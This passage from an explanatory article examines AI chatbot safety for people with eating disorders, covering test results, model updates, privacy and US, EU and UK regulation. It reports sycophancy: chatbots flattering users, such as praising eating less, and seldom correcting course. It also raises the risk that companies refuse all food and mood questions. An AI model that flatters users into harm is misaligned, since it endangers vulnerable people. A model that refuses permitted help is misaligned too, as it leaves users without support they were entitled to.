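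Claude was much worse at correcting course after flattering users. In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 did so in only 10% of conversations and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to training that made Haiku push back more, sometimes more than users liked. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the sycophancy conversations covered many subjects and Anthropic hadn't selected only those with bad replies. The result is still worrying for someone whose chatbot has been congratulating her on eating less, because her conversation would contain no mention of suicide to make the danger obvious.

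Fable 5.1 replied safely to over 99% of single risky requests about suicide and self-harm, but without the system prompt it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. Some of this apparent decline arises because the longer conversations were harder and one bad reply could make a whole conversation count as a failure. A model that got each reply right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 63% of 15-reply conversations without a mistake, even if it never got worse as the conversation went on. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's score on the longer conversations rose to 94%. The margins of error were wide, at 14 percentage points for the 60% score and 7 for the 94% score.

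Warning signs can also be spread over separate chats, so OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can draw on in a later conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests spanning several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so the 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 28% or from 70% to about 97%.

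Safety summaries would suit eating disorders well, because the signs can be just as scattered. But OpenAI uses them only for self-harm and harm to others, and it said it might next try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity.

### Control of updates

Tessa's upgrade showed that a safety test applies only to the version tested. Large developers now replace their models every few months. Among the new Claude models of 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were worse in some ways than earlier models at discussing suicide and self-harm, and Opus 5 more often mentioned calorie and body mass index figures when it warned users about eating too little. Anthropic found these problems before release and largely corrected them on its own website by changing the system prompt.

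A small fall in a score can mean a large relative rise in failures. Without the system prompt, the share of harmless replies about disordered eating fell from 96.89% with Opus 5 to 95.64% with Opus 5.5, so the share of failures rose by two fifths, from about 3.1% to 4.4%. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5. On the company's website, the difference between the models was within the margin of error, and the new model had improved in other ways.

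Companies that build products on these models have to manage this themselves. A diet-coaching app that switches to a newer model may have a different pattern of faults, and the developer's instructions may not correct them. Anthropic encourages such developers to add safeguards comparable to its own where users may be in distress.

In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, Liu and Liu propose stricter control, under which developers would test every minor release themselves and keep a record of changes. A new model, a revised prompt or a new source of health data might require an independent reassessment. Such a reassessment would probably have caught Tessa's generative feature. But Anthropic repairs faults by revising prompts, and an outside review of every revision would also delay those repairs. A workable rule would let a company make an urgent correction at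 once and have somebody check it afterwards.

### The cost to privacy

Software that looks for warning signs has to scan many conversations that contain none. Liu and Liu consider this easier to justify in a health chatbot, whose users know they are discussing health. A general-purpose assistant would have to scan conversations about tax returns and homework to find the few about food.

A record that a user may be in danger is sensitive. If a system notes that a woman may have anorexia, a leak of that note could harm her even if the note is wrong. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping its safety summaries only for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

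American users often have less legal protection than they may expect. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, generally covers healthcare providers, insurers and companies that work for them, but usually not conversations with consumer chatbots. Even if a user deletes a conversation, developers can't reliably remove its information from a model that has already trained on it. Liu and Liu would therefore exclude sensitive health conversations from training unless the user explicitly agreed.

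One proposal is to store as little as possible. If a user didn't consent to storage, the chatbot would keep a possible mental health disclosure only in a secure temporary store, then delete it unless somebody reported harm. This works for a single dangerous reply but less well when a chatbot gradually reinforces harmful behaviour, because by the time a relative notices a user's weight loss, the messages that encouraged it may have been deleted.

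Monitoring can also make the people it is meant to protect disclose less. A teenager who expects the chatbot to tell her parents may stop mentioning that she skips meals. A chatbot can at least avoid secrecy by telling the user before it contacts anyone, as ChatGPT does with trusted contacts.

### Wellness products and medical devices in the United States

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this distinction in its guidance on general wellness products, which it revised in January 2026. The guidance has long counted weight management and healthy eating as wellness, but a claim to treat an eating disorder such as anorexia makes a product a medical device.

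Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the company offers it for, not on who uses it. A general-purpose assistant that writes a diet for someone with anorexia is probably not a device, because its maker offers it for all sorts of tasks. A chatbot sold to help the same person recover probably is one. Legal requirements can therefore be stricter for a cautious recovery chatbot than for a general-purpose assistant that undermines recovery.

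If a chatbot is classed as a medical device, its maker generally has to tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that it may have contributed to a death or serious injury, a duty that makers of wellness products don't have. When the FDA's outside advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for that purpose.

Liu and Liu would classify products by what they can do instead of by how companies advertise them. A chatbot that gives treatment or medication advice would face the corresponding checks even if its maker called it a wellness tool. This would close the gap between the two chatbots above. But almost any general-purpose assistant can give such advice if asked, so a regulator would also need to set a threshold, perhaps based on how many people use a product for health.

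### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI since August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks but may not let it make therapeutic decisions. Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information. Ordinary diet advice isn't therapy under any of these laws, but the laws might apply if a company offered its chatbot as a treatment for bulimia.

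New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which are designed for or capable of a sustained, humanlike relationship with the user. Both states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to publish the protocol and to give break reminders to users they know are minors. Someone harmed by a violation of California's law can sue. Other states added chatbot laws in 2026.

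California's law may cover general-purpose assistants, since its definition includes chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, but the protocol it requires concerns suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's published protocol has the same scope and doesn't mention eating disorders. From July 2027, operators in California must also report how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. That figure would not show how many people the chatbot failed to recognise as needing help, or how many had an illness that it encouraged.

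### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU distinguishes medical from wellness software much as the United States does. Its Medical Device Regulation excludes software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing, so it would usually not cover a general-purpose assistant that gives diet advice.

The EU's AI Act applies more widely. Since August 2026, companies must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The act also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a character written to promote anorexia to teenagers, but it would be harder to apply to ordinary flattery.

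Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including those that lead to death or serious harm to health. This is the closest rule to a duty to report harm from a general-purpose assistant, but it helps only if the developer learns that someone was harmed and connects the harm to the model.

New EU rules on liability for defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful advice counts as a defect in the software or as information, which the rules exclude.

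In Britain, the Online Safety Act places content that promotes eating disorders in the most serious category of legal content harmful to children. Platforms must prevent children from encountering it, and search services must minimise the risk that they do. According to the regulator Ofcom, the act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share what the chatbot produces. It didn't originally cover private conversations with a chatbot that does neither. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but this wouldn't affect ordinary diet advice, which is legal.

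### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly, so it doesn't need to decide whether a chatbot is a medical device or a companion. At the end of September 2026, ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency had begun a broad investigation into the safety of AI systems that summer.

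In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law. The investigation covers far more than health, but it could give the government records of harmful conversations that outside researchers can't see.

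The FTC would have a fairly simple deception case if a company advertised its coach as safe for people with eating disorders without any evidence. If the company made no such promise, the FTC would have to show that the product was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. Nobody has the figures on harm that such a case would need.

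Families have also sued OpenAI, including Sam Nelson's parents, over his overdose, and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents' account is right, OpenAI detected the risk but did not act on it as it should have.

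The table summarises how these rules would probably apply to a general-purpose assistant that gives ordinary diet advice.

| Rule | Does it cover the assistant? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Probably not | Depend on a medical purpose |
| Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws | Probably not | Concern therapy and mental health care |
| New York and California companion laws | Possibly | Protocols concern suicide and self-harm |
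| EU Medical Device Regulation | Probably not | Excludes lifestyle software |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Doesn't set a standard for diet advice |
| UK Online Safety Act | In part | Protects children from eating disorder content |
| FTC's consumer protection powers | Yes | Usually apply only after harm or deception |

### Reporting harm and independent testing

Liu and Liu want an oversight system like those for medicines and medical devices. Users, relatives and clinicians would report harmful events through a standard channel. Developers would publish the number of events by severity, audit results and the changes they had made. Accredited outsiders would test products before release and at intervals afterwards. Fees from the industry could pay for this, as long as companies didn't choose their own examiners.

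They illustrate the system with an invented mental health chatbot for people aged 13 to 25 that has over a million users a month. After a critical event, the company would switch off the feature responsible within 24 hours where possible and notify regulators within 72 hours where the law required it. An independent board would then investigate. Users would keep access to crisis services throughout.

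Reports from relatives and clinicians would be especially useful for eating disorders, because users may not complain. An investigator would also need to know which version of the chatbot the person had used. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu) suggests tracking whether the model, platform, time and data sources are on record when someone reports harm. Without these details, the company may test a newer version and find nothing wrong.

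Reports alone couldn't show how common harm is. Ten reports might mean that ten people were hurt, or that ten thousand were and few complained. A company that made reporting easy would also look worse than one that made it hard. Independent tests would help, but outsiders with access only to the public product can see only the replies to their own messages. In March, for instance, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and stayed on the subject when they tried to change it.

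The main objection to strict duties is that they could take cheap help away from people who have no other. Partnership on AI notes that many people who rely on chatbots as a main or only source of mental health support have never had a diagnosis or treatment. If every bad reply could bring a penalty, companies might find it safest to refuse all questions about food and mood. Small charities might close useful services because, unlike large companies, they couldn't afford the lawyers and audits. Liu and Liu accept that overregulation could favour large companies and divert money from safety to paperwork. They also note that nobody yet has reliable figures on the cost of certification and audits.

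The objection is strongest against advance approval and heavy penalties for single mistakes, and much weaker against keeping a record of versions, publishing the results of tests on disordered eating or giving people a way to report harm. None of these last three requires a chatbot to refuse anyone. Liu and Liu count basic reporting among the cheaper safeguards. They also propose adjusting the duties to a product's reach and the severity of the harm it could do, so a scripted chatbot at one clinic would face fewer demands than an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.
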